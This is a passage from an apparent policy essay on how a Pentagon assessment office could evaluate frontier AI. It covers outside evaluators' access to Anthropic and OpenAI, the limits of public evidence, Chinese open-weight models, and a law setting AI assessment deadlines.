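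Two companies have given outside evaluators longer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

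This is much better access than outsiders had before. METR works inside both companies, so it could be especially useful if its agreements let it compare them. But a bank examiner works for the government and has legal authority, whereas these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. They also mainly study how capable and safe the models are. A defence assessor would want to know how an army could use the models, how many copies the company could run in a crisis, and how well it protects the weights from theft. The evaluators could help with some of these questions, but none of them works for the secretary of defense.

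### How much an assessor can learn from public evidence

A defence office may need this access less than it seems, because so much evidence about AI is public. Anyone can pay to use most of the leading models, and independent groups publish test results within weeks of a release. American analysts could not test a Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex themselves. In the 1950s, RAND's analysts did not know that the engines on Soviet bombers were unreliable.

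The 1992 assessment supports this view. Krepinevich used very little classified information, and ONA learned more than the CIA from the Soviet writings, some of them openly published, mainly because Marshall took the theory seriously. An office that is good at recognising important ideas might therefore identify the direction of an AI-driven change, and describe much of it, from public sources alone.

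Public evidence is less useful for judging when the change will come, because the companies see their next models first. METR's October study of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts, measured something that nobody could have measured well from outside the company. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a defence office using only public sources would have had to trust METR's summary or ignore it.

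A Pentagon office could now study some Chinese models more closely than the leading American ones. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so an American analyst can run and examine them on a private computer, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. The office would still know little about how the Chinese military used the models, which matters more for the balance between the two countries.

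The Pentagon's own use of AI is also mostly hidden from the public. An outsider can test a model's ability to summarise reports but cannot see whether it helped a headquarters choose better targets in Iran. Access to evidence of this kind would give a defence office its clearest advantage over METR or a university, if the Pentagon collected it.

The law that created the AGI steering committee also requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to use it on the department's major AI systems by January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, companies release new frontier models many times a year, so many of the models in use today will be obsolete by then. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so the requirement might not cover a powerful model that a few dozen planners used to plan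 a war. The law also excludes systems that are still in research or testing.
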